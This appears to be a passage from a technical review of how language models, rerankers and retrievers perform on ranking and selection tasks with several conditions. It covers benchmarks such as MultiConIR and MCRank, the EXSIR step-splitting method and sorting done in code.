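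Other tasks also get harder as the number of options grows. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with up to 640 options, only one of them correct. On a medical diagnosis task, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 98.5% of the time from five options, 77.5% from 160 and 49.0% from 640. The lower chance of a lucky guess explains almost none of that fall, because random guessing would score only 20% even with five options.

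Prompt length doesn't seem to be the main reason accuracy falls as the list grows. Lin and colleagues tested three small open models with the same options but with irrelevant text added, up to about 7,500 tokens, and accuracy fell by at most 8.5 points. Going from 5 options to 160 lowered the accuracy of one of these models, Phi-4-mini, from 85.0% to 9.0% on the diagnosis task. However, the irrelevant text was one short paragraph repeated many times, which a model can probably ignore more easily than 155 extra plausible diagnoses.

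### A checking prompt and a filter

Lo tried two changes to the task. The first was a prompt that told gpt-5.6-luna to identify every hard requirement and reject any apartment that failed one. It had almost no effect. The share of recommendations that broke a limit fell from 1.76% to 1.64%, and the dominance rate rose from 39.0% to 39.1%.

This is a poor test of whether checking helps a model choose. The prompt asked the model to check the limits, which it already followed, but not to compare the suitable apartments with one another. The answer format also left no room to write out the checks, and MCRank's step-by-step prompt has the same problem.

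The second change removed the 80 unsuitable apartments in code before the model saw the list, so the model could no longer break a limit and had only a third as many apartments to read. But the dominance rate fell only to 34.8%, and the average rent gap only from $498 to $467. The gaps are comparable because the renters and answer keys were the same. Most of the problem therefore came from comparing suitable apartments, not from having unsuitable ones in the list.

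### How far to trust the numbers

The dominance rate depends heavily on what is on the list. When Lo varied the lists for 80 renters, the rate was 17.6% with 20 suitable apartments, 39.2% with 40 and 51.1% with about 89. Each added apartment might dominate one of the model's picks, so the rate can rise even if the model chooses just as well. The 39.0% figure applies to lists with 40 suitable apartments and 80 near misses, and we can't compare it with rates from other studies.

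Lo prefers the rent gap for comparisons because it stayed between $518 and $564 in the same test. But it ranged from $111 to $465 in the list-length test, so it also depends on the list. The dollar amounts also come from expensive listings, with a median rent of $4,200 a month, about 1.76 times what recent tenants without rent assistance typically paid.

Some dominated picks may be due to neighborhood. The model was given each address, so it might have picked an apartment in a pleasant neighborhood over a cheaper one with a shorter commute. That would be reasonable for a renter who cares most about neighborhood, but it would break the explicit rule, which mentions only rent and commute.

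### What might cause the gap

Lo did not identify the cause. One possibility is that the models still weigh rent against commute or neighborhood despite the priority rule. The list-length results don't rule this out, because a longer list contains more apartments that are both fairly cheap and close to work. Researchers could test this explanation by removing the addresses and commutes, leaving only rent to compare.

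Another possibility is that the models stop looking once they have found a few good options. *CAVEAT* (2026) reviewed 200 online shopping sessions by AI agents and found that in failed sessions, the agent often compared only a few options before settling on a product that met the hard requirements. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, agents made worse choices for consumers when they received more search results. A measure of consumer welfare fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small share of the businesses, even when they had more to choose from.

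These agents had to open pages or contact sellers, whereas the housing prompt contained every apartment. But a model can favor the top of a list even when the whole list is in its prompt. On the diagnosis task with 160 options, the three small models that Lin and colleagues examined took 46% to 81% of their answers from the first fifth of the list, which contained only about 20% of the correct answers. Lo randomized the order of the apartments for each renter, so the saved answers could already show whether the picks cluster near the top.

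Models also overlook small differences. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed shopping agents eight products that were identical except that one was cheaper. When the price difference was small, GPT-4.1 chose one of the more expensive products about 9% of the time. Larger discounts made such mistakes less common, so overlooking small differences can't be the main reason models choose apartments that cost $900 a month too much.

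The models may also have done too little reasoning. Lo doesn't report the reasoning setting. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, the model's documentation page, lists six levels from "none" to "max", with "medium" as the default. The costs give a rough idea of how much the models wrote. An average call cost about $0.001 for gpt-5.6-luna and $0.015 for gpt-5.6-sol. At the prices Lo gives, that would buy only about 800 tokens of output, even if the input were free. GPT-5 used about 2,400 tokens per question on MCRank lists of five items. A run at the highest setting would show whether the gap is a limit of these models or a result of too little reasoning.

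Lo suggests giving the model a list already sorted by rent. If the gap disappeared, the difficulty would be in comparing rents, not in interpreting the rule. But a model that tends to pick from the top of the list would also do well if the cheapest apartments came first, so the test would need a second version with the most expensive apartments first.

### Choosing five and ordering all

The model is told to list the best apartment first, but the main scores don't depend on the order of the five picks. A model could choose the right five, list them in reverse and still have a rent gap of zero. A full ranking is a stricter test, because every apartment has to be in the right place, including those the renter would never consider.

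Long lists are also unlikely to explain the failures on MCRank, whose lists have at most seven items. With ten apartments and an explicit rule, gpt-5.6-luna included the cheapest one 93.7% of the time, and most of its decline came on longer lists. GPT-4 was a weaker model, but it got most three-item MCRank lists wrong once there was a second condition.

The housing results are more relevant to selecting items, the step before ranking them. If the recruiter had 80 applicants and asked a model for the five with the most experience, the model might leave out the best candidate, and ordering the shortlist correctly wouldn't fix that omission. A test could measure both steps by asking for the five cheapest apartments in order of rent, then scoring the selection and the order separately.

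## How search and reranking models handle queries with many conditions

Search is a harder version of the apartment problem. A search system has to find the few documents that meet a list of requirements among thousands or millions, too many for a large language model to read for every query. It therefore starts with models that need less compute, which can miss conditions in their own ways.

### How search systems score candidates

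Keyword search usually scores documents with a formula called BM25, which adds up points for each query word a document contains. Rare words earn more points, and each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. BM25 treats "physician" and "doctor" as unrelated words.

An embedding retriever copes better with synonyms. It turns the query into a vector $\mathbf{q}$, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for each document. The score is often the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

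$$s(q,d) = \frac{\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{d}}{\lVert \mathbf{q} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{d} \rVert}$$

The system can compute the document vectors in advance, which makes searching fast. But it has to compress each document into a vector before it receives the query.

Rerankers are slower than search models and work on a shortlist. A pointwise reranker often asks a language model whether a document answers the query and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. A pairwise reranker compares two documents at a time and can order them by number of wins, but a shortlist of 50 has 1,225 pairs. A listwise reranker writes out the order of several documents at once.

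Giving each document a single score can hide a missed condition. Suppose the score averages how well a document matches three conditions, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A document that matches them at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.67, so it ranks above a document that meets all three in less familiar wording and matches each at 0.6. Real similarity scores aren't simple averages, but they can fail in the same way. *CoDeR* (2026) describes the problem as documents that fit a query's topic but violate its explicit requirement. For example, a walnut cake recipe is close in meaning to a request for a cake without walnuts.

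### A full match against a near miss

*MultiConIR* tests 15 models on documents about books, movies, people, medical cases and legal cases. For each of 2,307 documents, GPT-4o picked ten sentences that each state a different condition, and wrote ten queries. The first query contains one condition, the second contains two, and so on up to ten. All the conditions come from the same document, so the benchmark measures how well models handle many conditions that don't conflict.

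GPT-4o also rewrote each sentence so that it no longer met its condition, usually while keeping the key terms. For example, a movie plot in which a character's careless spending "takes its toll" became one in which his frugality makes him richer. Swapping in the rewritten sentences one at a time produces documents that meet nine of the ten conditions, then eight, and so on down to none. A human check of 500 query–document pairs found that 2.4% had the wrong label.

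The first test compares the full match with a near miss that fails one condition in the query. The *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which the full match scores higher, so random scores would give 50%.

| Model | Type | 1 condition | 5 conditions | 10 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Keyword search | 28.59% | 37.38% | 39.87% |
| NV-Embed-v2 | Embedding retriever | 80.53% | 75.68% | 68.02% |
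| GritLM-7B | Embedding retriever | 82.08% | 76.40% | 75.95% |
| FollowIR | Pointwise reranker | 83.41% | 70.12% | 43.52% |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | Pointwise reranker | 87.14% | 74.29% | 44.87% |
| bge-reranker-v2-gemma | Pointwise reranker | 91.07% | 83.17% | 56.09% |
| RankZephyr | Listwise reranker | 92.72% | 84.57% | 66.84% |
| GPT-4o | General language model | 95.49% | 90.81% | 85.26% |

As queries went from one condition to ten, the nine embedding retrievers lost an average of 14.06 points and the four rerankers lost 35.76. The reranker bge-reranker-v2-gemma beat every retriever on queries with one condition but was only slightly better than a coin toss on queries with ten.

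BM25's win rate rose, which the researchers attribute to longer queries sharing more words with the documents. But it stayed below 50%, so BM25 still preferred the near misses, only less strongly. Keyword search is poorly suited to this test because a near miss can use the right words to state something different. In *MultiConIR*'s breakdown by subject, BM25's win rate rose from 19.72% to 49.77% on legal documents but hardly changed on books and people.

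### Number or position

Multiplying the success rates for single conditions can't explain these drops. The two documents differ on only one condition, no matter how many the query contains, so a longer query doesn't give the model more conditions to get wrong.

The position of the broken condition may explain much of the fall. The paper describes the near misses inconsistently, but by its formal definition, and in nearly all its printed examples, the broken condition is the last one in the query. Adding conditions therefore also moves the tested condition later, from first in a one-condition query to tenth in a ten-condition query.

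The second test helps separate them. It always uses the query with ten conditions and compares neighboring versions of a document, such as one that meets five conditions and one that meets four. The table shows the win rates of bge-reranker-v2-gemma in both tests, assuming the formal definition is correct.

| Condition on which the documents differ | Query stops at that condition | Query has all ten |
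|---|---|---|
| First | 91.1% | 88.0% |
| Fifth | 83.2% | 76.2% |
| Tenth | 56.1% | 56.1% |

Adding nine more conditions to the query lowered the win rate on the first condition by only three points. In ten-condition queries, the win rate was 32 points lower on the tenth condition than on the first. The number of conditions therefore seems to lower the win rate less than the headline figures suggest.

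The position of a condition in the query could explain the 32-point difference, but so could the number of conditions each document meets. In the second test, when two documents differ on the first condition, one meets only that condition and the other meets none, but when they differ on the tenth, one meets all ten and the other meets nine. A reranker that classifies whether a passage answers the query might reasonably output "yes" for both documents in the latter pair. To separate the two explanations, researchers could test documents that each fail a different one of the ten conditions and meet the other nine.

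Near-identical scores would also help explain why some win rates are far below the 50% or so that guessing would give. With ten conditions, FollowIR's win rate was 8.57% on people and 4.93% on legal documents, although it was 85.00% on movies. The win rate counts a tie as a loss, so a reranker that always gave both documents the same score would get zero. Reporting ties separately would show whether FollowIR scored the near misses higher or scored both documents the same.

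*MultiConIR* reports some direct signs of a position effect. In one example, a reranker's attention weights were uneven across the query, and the paper's earlier text says that later conditions received less attention as conditions accumulated. The paper also tested embedding retrievers by moving one condition through ten positions in a query otherwise made of placeholder tokens. Retrievers that average all the token vectors gave more weight to early positions, while retrievers that use only the final token's vector gave more weight to late ones. These case studies show how position could matter, but they don't measure how much it usually does.

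### Why GPT-4o did better

The researchers offer two reasons why rerankers' performance fell more than retrievers'. Many retrievers train on a wider mix of texts, and rerankers process the query and document as one input, which may make them more sensitive to complicated queries. To test the second idea, they padded the documents to 512 words with filler such as "The grass is green." This lowered bge-reranker-v2-m3's average win rate in the second test from 58.80% to 47.08%, but the win rate of LLM2Vec, an embedding retriever, fell further, from 70.90% to 54.35%. GPT-4o also processes queries and documents together, and it had the best results, so joint processing can't be the whole problem.

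GPT-4o wrote the queries and near misses and removed documents whose labels failed its own check, which might have given it an unfair advantage. The researchers therefore also ran the first test on two other general models. Averaged over the ten query lengths, the win rate was 91.20% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 90.47% for GPT-4o and 86.61% for Qwen3-32B. The general models' advantage over specialized search models is therefore probably real, though all three are also much larger than most of the rerankers.

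GPT-4o was also the least sensitive to wording. The third test rewrites the numbered list of conditions as a natural sentence and measures the *flip rate*, the share of comparisons whose result changes. The flip rate was 6.98% for GPT-4o, 8–15% for the embedding retrievers and 18–34% for the rerankers. Some of that difference follows from the win rates, because a model that gives two documents nearly equal scores will often reverse them after a small change in wording. A model that guessed at random would flip half the time.

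### Newer rerankers and a different measure

Size also matters among newer rerankers. *When Should Queries Be Decomposed?* (2026) tested Qwen3 rerankers on the same benchmark. On queries with four to ten conditions, the 0.6-billion-parameter version lowered nDCG by 4.1 points compared with no reranking. The study's figures imply that ordinary reranking with the 8-billion-parameter version raised it by about 5.7 points.

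*Beyond Global Similarity* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced MCMR, a benchmark of shopping queries whose conditions depend on both pictures and text. It has 3,997 queries and 104,981 products in clothing, shoes, jewelry and furniture. A typical query is for men's brown leather high-top work boots with slip-resistant soles for under $260. The photo shows some of these features, and the others appear only in the description.

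The best retriever put the right product first for 26.57% of queries. Lu and colleagues then used pointwise rerankers to reorder the top 50 products from another retriever, LLaVE-7B. The best reranker, lychee-reranker-mm, put the right product first 92.35% of the time. That figure can't cover all the queries, because LLaVE-7B's top 50 included the right product for only 72.01% of them. If it covers only those queries, reranking raised the rate from about 35% to 92.35% on them, and from 25.0% to about 66.5% across all queries.

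All five retrievers did better on MCMR when queries had more conditions. On a subset of 100 queries, Lu and colleagues varied the number of conditions from two to ten, half about the picture and half about the text. The share of queries with the right product in the top ten rose from 29% to 59% for LLaVE and from 22% to 57% for CORAL.

This is consistent with *MultiConIR* because the two benchmarks use different kinds of wrong answers. In the product benchmark, thousands of items might be brown and made of leather, but only one counts as correct, and each added condition rules out more of the others. In *MultiConIR*, the wrong answer is always a document written to meet every condition but one. Adding conditions can therefore make the right item easier to find while also making a near miss harder to reject. Lu and colleagues varied the number of conditions only for retrievers, so their results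 don't show whether the rerankers would perform as well with more conditions.

Other search tests in 2026 also gave mixed results. *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (2026) found that more conditions didn't consistently make scientific papers harder to find, but BM25 did worse on highly constrained queries. *LEAPS* (2026) reports that ordinary retrieval on the Chinese shopping site Taobao had an F1 score of 0.79 for queries with one condition and 0.32 for those with four or more. One cause was a strict matching rule that could return nothing when a query had too many conditions. Both studies used different queries for each number of conditions, so the queries with more conditions may have been harder for other reasons.

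In *TRIAD* (2026), a benchmark for image and text search, Qwen3-VL-Reranker-8B improved the order of the top 30 results on all six parts. However, it reached only 41–77% of the score that a perfect ordering of those 30 would have earned.

### Search rankers on conflicting conditions

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested three search rankers on MCRank, where conditions can conflict. Two of them, SFR and ColBERT, received the conditions as a search query and ranked the items by similarity to it. SFR is an embedding retriever. ColBERT keeps a separate vector for each token and matches every query token with the most similar token in the item. SFR did far worse than GPT-4, and ColBERT did much worse than its record in document search would suggest.

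These models were unlikely to succeed because they score each item without reference to the rest of the list, so they can't carry out an instruction to move the last item to the front. A condition that names Rome also makes Rome similar to the query, whether the user wants Rome first or last.

RankGPT, the listwise prompting method from *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?*, avoids that limitation because the model receives all the items together. With GPT-4, it beat the plain prompt when there was one condition, but its lead disappeared when there was more than one. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka point out that RankGPT is designed to rank documents from most to least relevant to a single query. That goal doesn't specify which condition to prioritize when they conflict.

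A model could do well on the other search benchmarks without being able to make that choice. In the second test of *MultiConIR*, for example, each document meets all the conditions met by the document ranked just below it, plus one more, so counting conditions, applying the lexicographic rule and using Pareto dominance all give the same order.

A test of priorities would need documents that meet different conditions. Suppose a user wants a movie directed by a woman (high priority), made in the 1990s (medium) and set in Paris (low). One movie meets only the first condition, and another meets only the other two. A model that counts the conditions met would rank the second movie higher, but the lexicographic rule ranks the first one higher.

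## Splitting the task into steps

A search model that gives each document a single score has to weigh every condition at once. The opposite approach is to give a language model one condition at a time. Alongside MCRank, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka proposed such a method called EXSIR, short for extracting the conditions, sorting them and iteratively ranking the items.

### How EXSIR works

The same model carries out three stages, each in its own prompt:

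1. **Extract.** The model receives the text of the conditions, without the items, and splits it into a numbered list.
2. **Sort.** The model arranges the conditions from lowest priority to highest.
3. **Rank.** The model applies the first condition to the items, applies the next one to the resulting list, and continues until no conditions remain.

A request with $k$ conditions takes $k+2$ calls, so three conditions take five. The low-to-high order works for the same reason that successive stable sorts do. For the five cities, the last call should return Montreal, Lagos, Nairobi, Rome, Berlin. The method also makes the self-referring conditions easier to interpret, because by the time the model has to move the last item to the front, its prompt contains a finished list with a definite last item.

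The drawback is that each call relies on the previous call's output. Suppose the model misjudges the length of "Montreal" in the first ranking call and puts it before Berlin. Moving the African cities to the front then gives Lagos, Nairobi, Rome, Montreal, Berlin, with only one pair in the wrong order. But the last call then moves Berlin to the front instead of Montreal, which puts seven of the ten pairs in the wrong order. Some other early errors do no harm because a later call corrects them. If the model's only mistake had been putting Montreal before Nairobi, the next call would have fixed it by moving Nairobi up with Lagos.

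The published ranking prompt also lacks an instruction to keep tied items in their current order. It only instructs the model to sort the items by the given condition. A model can therefore follow the prompt, return Nairobi before Lagos in the second ranking call, and lose the result of the first call.

### What EXSIR gained

The table shows exact match with the plain prompt and then with EXSIR.

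| Model, items and conditions | 3 items | 5 items | 7 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, short, two | 52.6% → 57.8% | 37.1% → 42.3% | 23.2% → 26.8% |
| o1-mini, short, three | 28.3% → 39.6% | 14.4% → 28.8% | 8.4% → 17.9% |
| GPT-4, short, two | 30.8% → 41.8% | 21.5% → 33.4% | 10.5% → 18.2% |
| GPT-4, short, three | 25.1% → 34.0% | 7.6% → 18.5% | 2.3% → 9.0% |
| o1-mini, paragraphs, two | 51.4% → 55.7% | 33.2% → 41.0% | 21.0% → 31.1% |
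| o1-mini, paragraphs, three | 28.9% → 35.4% | 14.0% → 17.2% | 7.5% → 11.6% |
| GPT-4, paragraphs, two | 32.1% → 44.4% | 17.1% → 20.3% | 11.9% → 14.9% |
| GPT-4, paragraphs, three | 25.5% → 33.1% | 6.4% → 8.1% | 0.6% → 1.8% |

The largest gain from splitting the task was 14.4 points, which doubled o1-mini's score on five short items with three conditions. With a single condition there is nothing to split, and no model's score changed by more than 1.6 points. On seven paragraphs, o1-mini gained 10.1 points with two conditions and 4.1 with three, but none of the other four models gained more than 3.0.

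EXSIR helped most where adding a condition had pushed scores furthest below what single-condition scores would predict. Adding a second condition had cut GPT-4's score for sorting three short items by size or height from 88.0% to 19.0%. EXSIR raised it to 61.0%, about what GPT-4's scores on single conditions would predict. In half of these lists, the second condition is a low-priority character count, so the last call is the sort by size, with an expected score of 88%. In the other half, a positional condition follows the sort. GPT-4 met positional conditions on their own 38.5% of the time, and multiplying the two rates gives an expected score of 34%. The average of the two halves is 61%. On these short lists, putting each condition in its own prompt seems to have removed the interference between them.

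For seven items, the same calculation predicts 47%, but GPT-4 scored 17.5%. Even if it got every list with a positional condition wrong, it sorted at most about 35% of the others correctly, compared with 67.5% when the sort was the only request. Unlike in the single-condition test, the items arrive in order of length instead of random order, and the extracted condition still carries its priority label, which the model may misread. Neither difference obviously explains why the problem didn't occur with lists of three. Rerunning the last call without the label, and then with the items shuffled, would show whether either matters.

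### Where the remaining errors are

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also measured how often each model extracted and sorted the conditions correctly:

| Items and conditions | o1-mini | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 | ChatGPT | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, two | 98.4% | 97.3% | 91.0% | 83.1% | 82.9% |
| Short, three | 95.0% | 96.7% | 87.2% | 79.6% | 81.5% |
| Paragraphs, two | 96.1% | 91.3% | 88.1% | 82.3% | 70.3% |
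| Paragraphs, three | 93.2% | 85.6% | 86.0% | 79.5% | 66.6% |

GPT-4 handled three conditions correctly for 96.7% of the short-item samples, but ranked only 34.0% of the three-item lists correctly. Mistakes in the first two stages could explain at most 3.3 of the 66 percentage points it lost, even if every one led to a wrong answer. At least about 95% of its failures therefore came after it had put the conditions in the right order, when it had to apply them to the items.

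This counts against Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's suggestion to save money by having a strong model such as GPT-4 extract and sort the conditions and a cheaper model do the ranking. With EXSIR, Mistral correctly ranked 15.2% of the three-item lists with three conditions. Perfect extraction and sorting would raise that to about 19%, compared with 16.7% for a random order. If only one stage can use the stronger model, it should be the ranking stage.

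Many of the errors occur in the final call. With EXSIR, GPT-4 met the high-priority condition for 50.7% of lists of three short items, up from 39.4%. If that rate applies to lists with three conditions, about three-quarters of its wrong answers failed on this condition, even though it was the only one in the final prompt. Splitting the task can't correct the model's misunderstanding of a phrase like "last from right". EXSIR didn't help when the medium-priority condition was also positional. GPT-4 scored 8.5% with it and 9.0% without it.

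### One prompt or five

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka put the same steps into a single chain-of-thought prompt to test whether the separate calls were necessary. This improved GPT-4's scores on short items, though by less than EXSIR did, but on paragraphs GPT-4 scored lower than it had with the plain prompt. Adding worked examples helped only slightly, and only when the examples had similar items and the same number and type of conditions as the problem.

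They conclude that the separate steps are valuable, but the two methods differ in other ways too. The chain-of-thought prompt asked for only the final list, so GPT-4 could not write down the intermediate orders, whereas EXSIR wrote one out after each ranking call. EXSIR also used five calls to handle three conditions, while the chain-of-thought prompt used a single call.

The instructions also differ. EXSIR's sorting prompt specifies sorting the conditions from lowest to highest priority, while the plain and chain-of-thought prompts don't give a direction. The chain-of-thought prompt only instructs the model to sort the conditions by priority and then apply them, so a model might start with the most important one and get a wrong order. Some of EXSIR's gain may therefore come from telling the model the rule, even for o1-mini, which can already reason step by step within one call.

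A later result suggests that one prompt may be enough for a strong reasoning model. On the multiple-choice version of MCRank, GPT-5's score rose from 81.6% to 98.0% when the prompt included a page of advice that GPT-5 had written after practice, without splitting the task across calls. A fairer test of EXSIR would compare it with a single prompt that states the low-to-high rule and lets the model write out each intermediate list. It would also allow both methods the same number of calls, so if EXSIR used five, the single prompt could be tried five times.

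### Judging each criterion separately

EXSIR's calls form a chain. The model can instead judge the items on each criterion independently and combine the results. A mistake on one criterion then can't affect the judgments on the others, and the calls can run at the same time.

*RARE*, which sums the reciprocals of each item's ranks, compared this approach with a joint prompt. GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 ranked the sentences of 100 long Wikipedia passages by five criteria, including clarity and specificity. The score was nDCG for the top three places, which gave credit for sentences that people had marked as evidence for a question.

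| Prompt and method of combining | GPT-5 Nano | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, overall quality only | 0.352 | 0.395 |
| One prompt listing the criteria, averaged scores | 0.325 | 0.395 |
| One prompt listing the criteria, fused ranks | 0.419 | 0.454 |
| Separate prompts, averaged scores | 0.391 | 0.424 |
| Separate prompts, fused ranks | 0.463 | 0.467 |

The table shows the better of two versions for averaged scores. With rank fusion, using a separate prompt for each criterion raised the score by 0.044 for GPT-5 Nano but only 0.013 for GPT-5, the stronger model. Each figure is the mean of five runs, and the results varied enough between runs that GPT-5's gain could be chance. Both models gained more from replacing averaged scores with rank fusion, which ignores the size of the scores.

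Rank fusion removes errors that come from badly calibrated scores, but it ignores priorities. A program could instead combine the separate judgments by the lexicographic rule. The model would then have to return groups of tied items when a condition only partly orders the items, because a complete order for "African cities first" would leave no ties for the character count to break.

Separate judgments can also look more accurate than they are. In *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, Farzi (2025) had a small open model, Llama 3 8B, grade passages from 0 to 3 on four criteria, with a separate prompt for each: how exactly the passage answered the query, how much of it was about the query, whether the topic matched, and whether the background was useful. A fifth prompt turned the four grades into one relevance label. An alternative version added the grades and converted the total to a label;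 a total of 10 to 12, for instance, became a 3.

In a 2024 challenge for such methods, the version with the fifth prompt came first on one of the two measures, with a rank correlation of 0.99. This means its labels put competing search systems in nearly the same order as human labels did. But only 39% of the individual labels matched the human ones. Nearly a quarter were off by two or more grades, and 92% of those were too high. Labels that are too high hardly change the ranking of systems if they favor every system equally, but they would matter a great deal in a shortlist of seven candidates, where each label determines a candidate's place.

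Farzi's results also give little evidence that four criteria were needed. On the challenge data, the topic grade alone produced a leaderboard as close to the human one as all four grades did. The full method took more than five times as long as a single-prompt method with the same model, but it lets a person check each grade and see where a bad label came from.

### Letting code do the sorting

A more thorough split leaves the model to supply facts and has a program order the items. For the five cities, the program could be this short:

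```python
cities = ["Rome", "Lagos", "Berlin", "Nairobi", "Montreal"]
africa = {"Lagos", "Nairobi"}              # from the model

cities.sort(key=len)                       # low priority
cities.sort(key=lambda c: c not in africa) # medium priority
cities.insert(0, cities.pop())             # high priority
```

The program counts the letters correctly, keeps tied cities in their current order and can't omit a city. The model only has to write the second line and, if it also writes the program, translate each condition into code.

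Asking a model for each item's value and sorting the answers in code works well for facts. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Access Paths for Efficient Ordering with Large Language Models*, tested several ways of sorting by a single criterion. For all three models tested, this method ordered 200 basketball players by height more accurately than having the model compare players. Letting the model search the web made the order almost perfect. Some of the remaining errors came from sources that disagreed, for instance because one had measured a player in shoes. On a list of countries by population, GPT-5 mini's figures gave a Kendall's tau of 0.996, so only about one pair in 500 was in the wrong order.

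When criteria are vague, however, comparing items can work better than scoring them one by one. Zhao and colleagues found this for passages ranked by relevance to a query. Su, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-Enhanced Relational Operators*, found a larger difference when models ordered the rows of database tables by criteria such as how well a restaurant suits Asian tastes. The table shows GPT-5's results. Tau is calculated only over the correct top items that each method found.

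| Method | Top items found | Tau | Cost per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank all rows in one prompt | 94.1% | 0.937 | $0.002 |
| Compare every pair | 92.9% | 0.907 | $0.182 |
| Sort by pairwise comparisons | 89.6% | 0.881 | $0.021 |
| Score each row, then sort the scores | 77.6% | 0.658 | $0.011 |

The cheapest method here was also the most accurate. Scoring did worst because the models gave many rows the same score, such as 80 or 90, and the program had to break the ties arbitrarily. A score for taste has no unit that keeps its meaning from one prompt to the next, as a height does, so the model must be given the alternatives together. Splitting a task by item can therefore remove necessary information.

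Extracting the facts also introduces errors. Su and colleagues had models fill in a new column from the rest of a table, such as working out each row's state from its location. GPT-5 scored 0.838 with one row per prompt and 0.816 with all the rows together. If each value had an independent 83.8% chance of being right, all seven values in a list would be right only 29% of the time. A wrong value doesn't always change the order, but the program can't detect one that does.

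For longer tables, one row per prompt is also more reliable. Su and colleagues found that GPT-5 made no errors in picking out football players born after the fall of the Berlin Wall when each prompt contained one player. When one prompt contained all the players, it did well with fewer than 100, but its output became unusable somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000, even though the prompt was still well within the model's input limit.

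Sorting itself is probably not the main difficulty on lists as short as MCRank's. Herbold had seven models sort plain numbers and words, and they handled short lists fairly well, with no significant differences between the models on lists of up to eight items. Extra reasoning sometimes made the results worse. A version of DeepSeek-R1 often wrote out the list repeatedly to check it, and each copy was another chance to lose an item or break the format. Herbold used one sorting key per list and named sorting by several keys as a task for a harder version of the test.

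On a short list, code helps by applying the rule correctly. It applies the conditions in the order given and changes nothing that a condition leaves open. It doesn't help with a misread condition, which may have caused many of GPT-4's errors with EXSIR. A program written with "last from right" misread as the right-hand end will put the item there every time. The housing audit is a clearer case for code, because the prompt already contained every rent. Removing unsuitable apartments in advance left most of the rent gap, but a program that also sorted the rest by rent would have closed it.

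Most real requests mix facts with judgments, so the method can vary by condition. Zhao and colleagues' system makes a similar choice by first asking the model whether factual knowledge is enough to order the items. If it is, the system collects values with the help of web search. If not, it runs several methods on a small sample and uses the results to choose among them.

The recruiter's request needs both kinds of step. Years of NLP experience and graduation dates are in the résumés, so a model can copy them into a table for the recruiter to check, and a program can sort by them. Whether someone is over-qualified is a judgment about the job and the other applicants, so the model should see all four résumés together and name one person. The program then moves that person to the end. If the model names Lindqvist instead of Okafor, the program will put the wrong candidate last, even though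 it sorts the other three correctly.
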